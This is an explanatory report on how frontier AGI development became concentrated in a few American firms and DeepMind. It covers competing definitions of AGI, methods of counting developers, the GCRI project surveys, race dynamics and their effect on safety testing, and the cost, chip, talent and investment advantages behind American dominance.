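# The concentration of frontier AGI development in a few American firms and DeepMind, and its effect on safety

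## What does it mean to say that a few firms are building AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work that people do. In the early 2020s, a small number of organisations said they aimed to build it and had the means to make a serious attempt. Almost all were American companies. The main exception, DeepMind, was based in London but belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether having so few developers makes the technology safer or more dangerous. The question is hard partly because it is unclear who counts as building AGI. Depending on the measure, the count can be dozens of organisations, about ten, or three to five.

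Most of the effort now goes into large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Each is a single system, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can write, program, answer questions and operate software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A frontier developer, or "lab", is an organisation that trains frontier models. Compute is the computing power used to train and run them, and it comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Because the highest capability keeps rising, a developer that stops spending can cease to be a frontier developer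 even if it stays in business.

### A declared aim

The term AGI is older than the companies now associated with it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could do nearly any task that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the phrase independently in 2001 as a book title, and a small research field grew up around that book. Wang recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), an online introduction, that about 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006. They then started their own conferences and journal because mainstream AI did not share their outlook, but they never agreed on a definition of AGI.

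The companies have not settled on a single definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

OpenAI's definition of AGI has two requirements, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. Google DeepMind's definition also requires breadth but doesn't mention autonomy, which Dragan and colleagues treat as something that developers could combine with AGI. OpenAI also requires the system to outperform humans, while Google DeepMind requires it only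 to match them. A system that matched people on every reasoning test but needed an employee to steer it through each job would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

Researchers who want a stricter test disagree even about which humans to compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and would rank a system against them on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult.

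For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the clause's changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would decide whether the threshold had been met. They revised their terms again in April 2026, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

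By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves. Business Standard noted that the launch materials for Astra made no formal claim of AGI. Asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI achieved, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this remark as confirmation that AGI has become a marketing term.

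"Building AGI" describes an intention more than a distinct kind of engineering. Two companies can train very similar models by very similar methods while only one announces AGI as its goal. Anthropic trains frontier models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead. A contract can also keep a company from pursuing AGI, regardless of its ability. Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, but until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains.

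The label also has commercial value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". An expert interviewed by Information Age agreed, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. A company's statement that it is building AGI is evidence about its plans, but it also reaches investors and recruits.

### Three ways to count

The most literal method is to count the organisations that say they are trying to build AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, did this in 2017 and again in 2020. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* drew on the field's journal and conference proceedings, web searches, a company database, a code-sharing site and suggestions from readers. It found dozens of projects, and describes its total as a lower bound because it could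 count only projects that had published information about themselves.

A count of this kind gives a professor with a few students the same weight as a company with thousands of staff. Wang's list of representative projects includes ChatGPT alongside ACT-R, a model of human thought developed by psychologists, and Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. When Fortune (2021) linked AGI with only a few companies, naming DeepMind and OpenAI, it used a much narrower idea of who mattered than GCRI had a year earlier.

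A stricter method is to count organisations by the models they have released. An organisation qualifies if it has released a model close to the best of its time, whatever it says about its goals. Someone has to choose a test and a margin to define "close", and a developer six months behind the leader may pass or fail depending on that choice. The method also measures only past releases, and it misses models that a company keeps to itself.

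No official register lists the firms building AGI. The closest substitute is the membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But membership is voluntary. METR's briefing *AGI* cites four companies as having said they intend to build AGI: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the forum's list.

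The remaining method is to count the firms with enough chips to train the next frontier model. This gives a much shorter list than counting the firms that declare AGI as their goal, because few can afford the billions of dollars that 100,000 GPUs cost. However, companies seldom publish full inventories of their chips. Many developers also rent computing power, so an analyst has to decide whether to credit the developer that trains a model or the company that owns the data centre.

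An invented field of 40 organisations shows how much the results of the three methods can differ. The last column gives each organisation's share of the field's total compute.

| Organisation | States AGI as its goal | Has released a frontier model | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| Company B | Yes | Yes | 22% |
| Company C | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Company D | No | Yes | 12% |
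| Company E | Yes | Yes | 7% |
| Five mid-sized companies | Yes | Yes | 2% each |
| Thirty university groups and start-ups | Yes | No | 0.1% each |

Thirty-nine developers, all except Company D, say they aim to build AGI. Ten developers have released models. Three organisations hold at least 15 per cent of the compute, four hold at least 10 per cent, and five hold at least 5 per cent. All of these counts are correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. The count of 39 is useful for estimating how many research groups might stumble on a new idea. Only the three to five organisations with the most compute could train a model larger than any before it, and they include Company D, which never mentions AGI.

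### Why a count of firms can mislead

A list of company names doesn't show who owns the companies or who supplies their chips. Suppose Company B and Company E are divisions of the same parent. The number of labs is the same, but one board controls both budgets and can move chips between them. Company D might also own a third of Company A, and all five of the largest companies might buy their chips from one manufacturer.

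Concentration is what matters in that case. It is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of an activity or input, here frontier AI development. Economists can measure it by squaring each organisation's share, adding the squares, and dividing one by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized organisations that would give the same degree of concentration, so forty organisations with equal shares would score 40. The invented field scores about 5.4, because the thirty small groups add almost nothing to the sum. If Companies B and E are counted as one, the score falls to about 4.6. Even that score ignores Company D's stake in Company A and the common supplier, so it can still overstate how divided the field is.

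There are real examples of each of these complications. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI's for-profit company at 32.5 per cent, excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The two companies are separate members of the Frontier Model Forum, but Microsoft profits when OpenAI does well. Google DeepMind was formed by merging DeepMind and Google Brain. Both labs already belonged to the same parent company, so counting them as two rivals overstated the competition between them even before the merger.

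Ownership and supply matter for safety because a parent company can overrule a lab's plans, an investor can press for faster products, and a government can apply a rule to the whole field through a supplier that serves everyone. But a shareholder does not necessarily control the company it has invested in, and two firms that share a supplier may still compete fiercely for customers.

### Racing, and what it does to safety

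Race dynamics are the incentive to move faster, and perhaps less carefully, because a rival may arrive first. Suppose two labs each have a new model that needs six months of safety testing. If both test, they release at the same time and neither gains an advantage. If one skips the tests, it gets half a year of customers and publicity while the other waits. Each lab can decide to skip the tests because its rival may do so, and both then release untested models even though both would have preferred that both test. Felstead, a legal scholar, draws on earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues to call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party believes it is better off defecting.

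OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it worried the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI judges which projects qualify and how close they are, so the promise is weak protection against the temptation to keep racing.

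Safety competition is the effect of rivalry on safety effort, which can rise or fall as a result. In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts its precautions to keep pace with the others. Anthropic hopes for the opposite, a race to the top, and its strategy depends on it. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company by the commentator Dubach, explains the reasoning. On this view, a lab that cares about safety has to be commercially competitive, because otherwise labs that care less will set the frontier. A leading lab can publish its safety practices, hire the best researchers and speak to governments with credibility, and rivals will copy the practices when they see them working. The copying is the least certain step. Rivals may well copy a precaution that pleases customers or keeps regulators away, but they have little reason to copy one that takes months and has no benefit customers can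 see. Felstead accepts that safety may be profitable where the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but he expects fierce competition to distort the calculation.

People who agree that the field is small disagree about whether that helps safety. Optimists expect a few developers to be easier to monitor and better able to agree, since inspectors can visit four companies but could never keep up with forty, and four chief executives can negotiate in one room. Felstead writes that the companies might agree to test each other's models, report accidents and near-misses to one another, or pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. GCRI also saw room for cooperation in 2020, but it was looking at dozens of projects and had different reasons. Most of the projects were in the United States and allied countries, many were connected to one another, and there was a partial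 consensus about ethics.

The more pessimistic expectation is that a few developers will hold unchecked power and race harder because the prize is so large. A handful of executives would decide how quickly the technology arrives and how much testing it gets. GCRI worried that the growing number of corporate projects could put profit ahead of safety and the public interest, and OpenAI pledges in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Large companies can also make agreements that benefit themselves at their customers' expense, which is why antitrust law restrains deals between competitors.

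Much of the disagreement about how this concentration affects safety is over how much a company would gain by reaching AGI first rather than second. If the first company gains a lead that nobody can close, a few well-funded rivals have strong reasons to hurry and little reason to trust one another. If coming second is also worth a great deal, they can wait for each other's safety tests without losing much.

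## Which organisations were building AGI in the early 2020s, and where?

In 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published what it called the most thorough description yet of the world's AGI projects. It listed 72 projects, most of them tiny. Of the twelve American and British organisations with the best claim to have been building AGI between 2020 and 2023, only four are on the list. GCRI considered a fifth but left it out, and the other seven launched later. The overlap is small partly because of timing and partly because of what researchers in 2020 thought AGI work looked like.

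### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) made the first attempt to list every active AGI project and describe its goals and attitude to safety. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most belonged to universities or companies. Most were in the United States, and all the larger ones were either there or in an allied country.

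Baum, GCRI's executive director, repeated the exercise with two colleagues between June and September 2020. They counted a project if it said it was working on AGI, or if it was trying to build something that researchers consider to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence). It also had to have shown some public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post. Projects that had since closed still counted, so the 72 include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had already shut down.

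The researchers set aside another 39 projects that described themselves with words like "AGI" or "superintelligence" but showed little sign of working on either. GCRI suggested that some might be using the terms to attract attention, for instance from search engines.

For each project that qualified, the researchers read websites, papers and press coverage and recorded the type of institution, whether it published its code, any military links, its country, its stated goals, its engagement with safety and its size. They recorded profit as a goal only if the project said so outright, so just three projects have that label, although 45 of the 72 belonged to for-profit companies. Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity.

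Most of the rise from 45 projects to 72 came from better searching. GCRI found 26 of the 39 newly listed projects through methods that Baum hadn't used in 2017, mainly searches of the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the new entries had already been active in 2017. When GCRI recounted that year with the new methods, it found at least 70 projects. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped and 15 others had started, so the field had grown by two projects in three years.

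The projects that Baum missed in 2017 were also small. None of the 39 new entries had more than about 30 full-time staff. His original survey therefore probably included all the large projects of its time, even though it missed about a third of the total.

### What the 72 projects looked like

Almost half of the projects (32) were led from the United States, five from China and four from the United Kingdom. The projects spanned 37 countries, counting those with only a partner or a secondary office, but their leaders worked in 23. Twenty projects operated in more than one country, including six in both the United States and China. GCRI took this as a sign of cooperation between the two countries more than competition.

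The projects varied enormously in size. The researchers estimated how many people at each project worked on AGI, then adjusted the estimate for other signs of size, such as funding and publications.

| Size | Approximate full-time staff | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small to medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium to large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

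The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, that aimed to simulate brains on computers. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, as much as OpenAI's founders had pledged to OpenAI. The two medium-to-large projects were Microsoft's AI research group and Vicarious, a San Francisco company working on robots. The smallest were hobby projects that took up less than one person's working week.

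GCRI could determine the attitude to safety of only 34 of the 72 projects. Of these, 18 did some dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without doing any, and four dismissed it. GCRI concluded that neglect of safety was probably widespread, but accepted that some projects might be working on it in private.

The count of 18 projects "active" on safety gives little idea of how much safety work they did, because a project could qualify with very little. Leabra, a university project that models the brain's neurons, qualified because of a paper with some initial ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. Susaro, a small company, qualified by promising an "unprecedented degree of safety", although its leader had called a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. The same category included DeepMind and OpenAI, which were collaborating on long-term safety research.

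GCRI also saw a divide between companies, which tended to engage with safety, and universities, which tended not to, but its figures support this only weakly. Nineteen of the 42 purely corporate projects (45 per cent) worked on safety or acknowledged it, compared with five of the 13 purely academic projects (38 per cent). Two more academic projects that engaged with safety would have reversed the order.

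Nine projects had military links, two had none, and GCRI couldn't tell for the other 61. A link could be as slight as a research grant. Most of the nine were doing basic science, several with money from American military research agencies, and two Chinese projects had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had worked for American defence agencies on problems such as terrorism analysis, and Soar, whose spin-off company advertised military applications. GCRI found no public evidence that any armed force was pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose, though a secret programme would not have appeared in its sources.

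The researchers acknowledged that they may have missed projects that were secret or that published in other languages, since they searched mainly in English. Six projects that were active in 2017 became publicly visible only later, which suggests that a similar number were not yet visible in 2020. The researchers also had to judge what counted as AGI research, and warned that others could classify the same evidence differently.

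### Why the later leaders are missing

One of those judgements had a large effect on the list. GCRI left out projects that worked only on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and related techniques, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning was already the dominant method in AI, so there were too many of these projects to examine one by one, and they would have far outnumbered the others on the list. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI.

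GCRI left Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group in California, out of its 72 AGI projects because it classed the group's focus as narrow AI, meaning systems for particular kinds of task. It did note that Google Brain had done some AGI work with DeepMind. Yet Google Brain researchers had also helped to invent the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. GCRI also searched for AGI projects at Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none.

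GCRI recognised the risk in this choice, writing that the field would look "substantially different" from its description if AGI could come from deep learning. This was the most important of its caveats, because the leading general-purpose models of the following three years were all deep-learning systems. Many of the survey's other approaches, such as hand-built models of human reasoning, played little part in them.

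Narrowing the 72 projects to about ten therefore requires considering more than their size. Fifty-three had about 15 staff or fewer, far too few to build and run the largest models of the time. The two Swiss projects had enough staff but were simulating brains, and Vicarious was building software for robots. That leaves DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft from the top of the size table. Some smaller groups also belonged to companies that could afford to train large models, notably Facebook, Baidu and Tencent. Excluding the two Chinese companies leaves DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Facebook, which soon became Meta.

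The other eight candidates were not in the survey. They are Google Brain and seven companies that launched after the researchers had finished collecting their data: Anthropic, Inflection, Adept, xAI, Magic, Imbue and Keen Technologies. In *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth described this wave of new independent labs as a challenge to the idea that leading results had to come from a few established organisations. They also pointed out that the hardware remained highly concentrated. Researchers could share models and code freely, but the leading experiments still needed specialised chips and large training budgets.

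### Twelve candidates

The table lists the American candidates and DeepMind. The dates in the fifth column refer to public statements by the organisations or their leaders. Model sizes are in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training to give a model its abilities.

| Organisation | Country | Owner | Founded | Statement about AGI | Main large model, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
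| OpenAI | US | Its own nonprofit parent, with Microsoft as a major investor | 2015 | Charter, April 2018 | GPT-4 (2023), size undisclosed |
| DeepMind | UK | Alphabet | 2010 | Research paper, 2016: AI "needs to be general" | Gopher (2021), 280 billion |
| Google Brain | US | Alphabet | 2011 | None; GCRI classed it as narrow AI in 2020 | PaLM (2022), 540 billion |
| Microsoft | US | Public company | 1975; AI research group 2017 | Investment in OpenAI to develop AGI, 2019 | Megatron-Turing NLG (2021, with Nvidia), 530 billion |
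| Meta AI | US | Meta | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg, January 2024 | OPT (2022), 175 billion |
| Anthropic | US | Independent | 2021 | Avoids the term; aimed at "reliable" and "steerable" AI, 2021 | Claude 2 (2023), size undisclosed |
| Inflection | US | Independent | 2022 | Presented itself as a maker of personal assistants | Inflection-2 (2023), size undisclosed |
| Adept | US | Independent | 2022 | Launch announcement, April 2022: "general intelligence" | Persimmon (2023), about 8 billion |
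| Magic | US | Independent | 2022 | AGI Readiness Policy, July 2024 | LTM-1 (2023), a programming model, size undisclosed |
| Imbue | US | Independent | 2022 (public launch) | Launch as Generally Intelligent, October 2022 | Over 100 billion by its own account (2023), unreleased |
| Keen Technologies | US | Independent | 2022 | John Carmack, its founder, August 2022 | None |
| xAI | US | Independent, led by Elon Musk | 2023 | Elon Musk, July 2023 | Grok-1 (2023), 314 billion |

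Parameter counts roughly indicate the scale of an effort, but they are a poor measure of a model's ability. In 2022, DeepMind built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. DeepMind used far more text to train it, and it performed better than the larger model. Benaich and Hogarth concluded that developers should not have relied on size alone when deciding how to spend their training budgets. Developers also became more secretive about size as competition grew, so figures are often missing for the most capable models of 2023.

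Companies' public statements didn't always make clear whether they were building AGI. *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022) describes Adept, Inflection and the Canadian company Cohere as rivals in a race to build digital assistants for work, and doesn't mention AGI. Adept had raised $65 million, and its founders included researchers from the team that invented the Transformer. In its demonstration, a user asked the software in plain English to pull population figures from a database, chart them, and fix the chart's overlapping labels. Its chief executive, David Luan, told Kahn the goal was a "universal teammate", which could mean an office product or something close to AGI, depending on how literally one takes "universal". Adept's launch announcement two months earlier had used the phrase "general intelligence".

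"About ten" is a fair count for only part of the period. At the end of 2020, only five of the twelve organisations listed existed: OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain, Microsoft's group and Meta's. Six more had launched by the end of 2022, making eleven. In 2023 xAI launched and Google Brain merged into DeepMind, so the total stayed at eleven, or ten without Keen, which had no large model.

A stricter test would require an organisation to have named AGI as its own goal by the end of 2023 and to have released or described in detail a model on the scale of the largest of the time. Most of the candidates fail it:

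- Keen had no such model, and Adept's was far too small. Magic's was a specialised programming tool, and Imbue had released nothing that outsiders could examine.
- Google Brain and Inflection had large models but hadn't declared AGI as their goal. Meta had the models as well, but Zuckerberg's announcement came a few weeks too late.
- Microsoft trained one of the largest models of 2021, but its route to AGI ran through OpenAI, whose contract barred it from pursuing AGI alone.
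- Anthropic fails on vocabulary, since by 2023 its models were among the best available.

OpenAI and DeepMind qualify for most of the period, and xAI qualifies from November 2023, when it announced Grok-1. Anthropic would be the fourth if judged by its models rather than its choice of words, and Meta would be the fifth if the deadline were a month later. The smaller labs that don't qualify still matter to the history, because investors were willing to fund new attempts at general AI, but none of them had the resources in 2023 to train a rival to GPT-4.

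Microsoft's ties to OpenAI already complicated the count of AGI projects in 2020. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and GCRI listed it as an OpenAI partner while counting Microsoft's own research group as a separate project.

Nine of the eleven American candidates had their main offices in or near San Francisco. The other two were Microsoft, near Seattle, and Keen, in Dallas. The wider field of 2020 was more spread out. Only 13 of the 32 American projects that GCRI identified were in California, largely because many of the others were at universities around the country.

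### Counting DeepMind by location or by owner

This list can't show how far the United States led the world, because it leaves out Chinese developers as well as companies such as Cohere. Worldwide counts, such as the one Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes every year, are better evidence. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. Universities had released most such models until 2014. In the report's introduction, Jack Clark and Ray Perrault wrote that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI. Clark saw this change closely as a co-founder of Anthropic.

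The same index breaks the 2022 models down by country. American institutions contributed to 16, British ones to eight and Chinese ones to three, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade*. A model with contributors in two countries may be counted twice, and many of the models had nothing to do with AGI. Even so, Britain's clear second place is surprising, since it had only one of the twelve candidates.

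DeepMind is the most likely explanation. The national total doesn't show how many of the eight British systems were DeepMind's, but the company announced at least four prominent systems in 2022: Chinchilla; AlphaCode, which wrote computer programs; Flamingo, which answered questions about images; and Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. If the index included all four and credited them only to Britain, they made up half of the British total.

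DeepMind's work can be counted as British or American, depending on what the map is for. GCRI's entry for the company supports either choice, since it lists the United Kingdom as the lead country and Google as the lead institution. Counting DeepMind as American has very different effects on different measures.

| Measure | DeepMind counted by location | DeepMind counted by owner |
|---|---|---|
| GCRI's 72 projects (2020) | US 32, UK 4 | US 33, UK 3 |
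| GCRI's four large projects (2020) | Switzerland 2, US 1, UK 1 | Switzerland 2, US 2 |
| The twelve candidates (2020–2023) | US 11, UK 1 | US 12 |
| Significant models of 2022, if four were DeepMind's alone | US 16, UK 8 | US 20, UK 4 |

Counting DeepMind as American barely changes the national totals in the count of 72 projects, because every project carries the same weight. The other three British projects were a nonprofit and two small companies. The effect is much larger when scale is taken into account. If DeepMind alone had built all eight British models, reclassifying it would bring the American total for 2022 to 24 and the British total to zero.

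Whether DeepMind is counted as British or American, China has three models and the United States and Britain together have 24. The choice therefore doesn't affect a comparison between China and the Western allies, but it matters a great deal when asking which government could regulate the leading labs. British law applied to DeepMind's offices and staff in London, while its parent company was subject to American law.

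The worldwide counts also show that the figure of "about ten" depends heavily on a demanding standard, since many organisations could train a useful general-purpose model by 2023 but very few could train one to match GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 149 foundation models released in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Nearly two-thirds were open-source, so other developers could build on them without paying for the original training. Companies alone produced 51 of that year's "notable" models, universities 15, and the two together another 21, a record for such collaborations.

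## Why were there so few, and why mostly in the United States?

Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but running it for one more customer costs little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its development costs over more sales, and small producers struggle to compete. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. By late 2026, however, there were about five leading American developers. The argument explains much of why the field is small, but later evidence contradicts parts of it.

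### How average cost falls

A developer has to pay for computing power, data, staff and energy before it has any customers. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that these costs came to more than $100 million for GPT-4. Adapting the finished model to a particular business costs much less, partly because the business usually supplies the data, and each answer costs very little. The same model can plan a holiday or check a computer program, so the developer can spread its costs over many kinds of work.

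Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on new models and $60 a year on serving each user. Both figures are invented.

| Users | Development cost per user | Serving cost per user | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $600 | $60 | $660 |
| 100 million | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| 1 billion | $6 | $60 | $66 |

A newcomer with 10 million users would have to charge each of them $660 a year to break even, ten times as much as a company with a billion users. If it charged $66 to match the larger company, it would lose about $5.9 billion a year, and its investors would have to cover the loss until it grew.

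The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the number of developers. If a billion people each pay $120 a year and cost $60 each to serve, $60 billion is left for development. That could support ten developers spending $6 billion each, but only two if competition pushes each one's spending to $30 billion. A company building a less capable model for $600 million would need only 100 million users to bring its average cost per user down to $66. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected very few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

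### Testing the argument against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a detailed breakdown of a frontier developer's costs. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. About $2.4 billion went on serving paying customers, and the site estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

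Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in those six months. Serving them cost about 15 cents of each dollar, down from 88 cents a year earlier, so the claim that models are cheap to run described Anthropic's business poorly in early 2025 but well by 2026. Marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell its models took roughly another 19 cents.

Development costs are less "fixed" than the term suggests. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose to about five times its level a year earlier, because a developer that stops improving its models falls behind. The final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development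 in 2025, including roughly $8 billion on compute. The $100 million estimate for GPT-4 covers the training of one model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but competing at the frontier now costs billions of dollars a year.

Rising costs alone should have reduced the number of developers, as they do in the invented example, which holds the market constant. But a market that grows faster than development costs can support more companies, and Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year when its development compute grew fivefold.

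A shortage of chips also makes monopoly harder, because one company can supply the whole market only if it has enough chips. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Customers it can't serve have a reason to go elsewhere, even if they would prefer its models.

Vipra and Korinek also expected the first successful companies to have a strong advantage, but to need continued heavy investment to keep it. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote in 2023. Anthropic's revenue that year was only $41 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI among the 85,000 businesses whose spending the payments company Ramp tracks, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. OpenAI's early lead didn't keep Anthropic out, but Anthropic was unusually well funded for a start-up.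 Google was already a major investor by 2023, and Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars.

### Scarce chips, people and data

A company with enough money still has to find the chips. Anthropic's prospectus links the company's growth in 2026 to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Anthropic has since committed more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade, according to Daily Sabah. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Tom's Hardware put its total commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. A start-up without revenue would struggle to make such commitments, and the large orders leave fewer chips for everyone else. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

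Skilled people are also scarce. It takes years to train a researcher who can help build a frontier model, so newcomers have to recruit from the leaders, usually at higher pay. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought it the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data. The deal was part of a wider effort to hire researchers from Meta's rivals.

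The evidence that data is a barrier is weaker. Vipra and Korinek thought that companies with private stores of emails, searches and videos would have an advantage. Google and Meta have far more of this data than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet OpenAI and Anthropic became the commercial leaders. Careful selection of training data can also make up for some differences in scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers removed duplicates and poor material from its training data.

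Secrecy has probably become a larger obstacle for newcomers than data. In 2017, anyone could read Google's paper on the Transformer and build on it. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's index, so a newcomer has to rediscover methods that its rivals already use.

### The American advantage

High costs explain why there are few developers. Most are American partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already the leading cloud companies, which rent computing power to other businesses. They had data centres, engineers and large profits before chatbots became commercial products. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek observed that every company building the most advanced models had ties to an established large technology company. The three cloud companies still took 61 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter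 of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза*.

The sums they can invest are hard to match elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call the hyperscalers, spent $230 billion on capital investment in that quarter, more than double the figure a year before. All except Microsoft now spend more on investment than their operations bring in, so they have begun to borrow and sell shares. Understanding AI reports that this is a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company.

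American start-ups can also raise far more from private investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). This gap somewhat overstates China's disadvantage, because the Chinese government also finances AI through its own investment funds.

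American companies lead in designing and buying AI chips more than in making them. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. But a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. US export controls also restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy.

The United States also started with many of the researchers. When the think tank MacroPolo counted papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, Google came first and Stanford University a distant second. Google's total included DeepMind's papers, so some of those researchers were in London. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

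These advantages reinforce one another, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Researchers go where the chips are, and investors follow the researchers. In Epoch AI's list of notable models from 2025, institutions in the United States contributed to 50, against 30 for China, five for South Korea and one each for Britain, France and Canada. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the list isn't a complete census.

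### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

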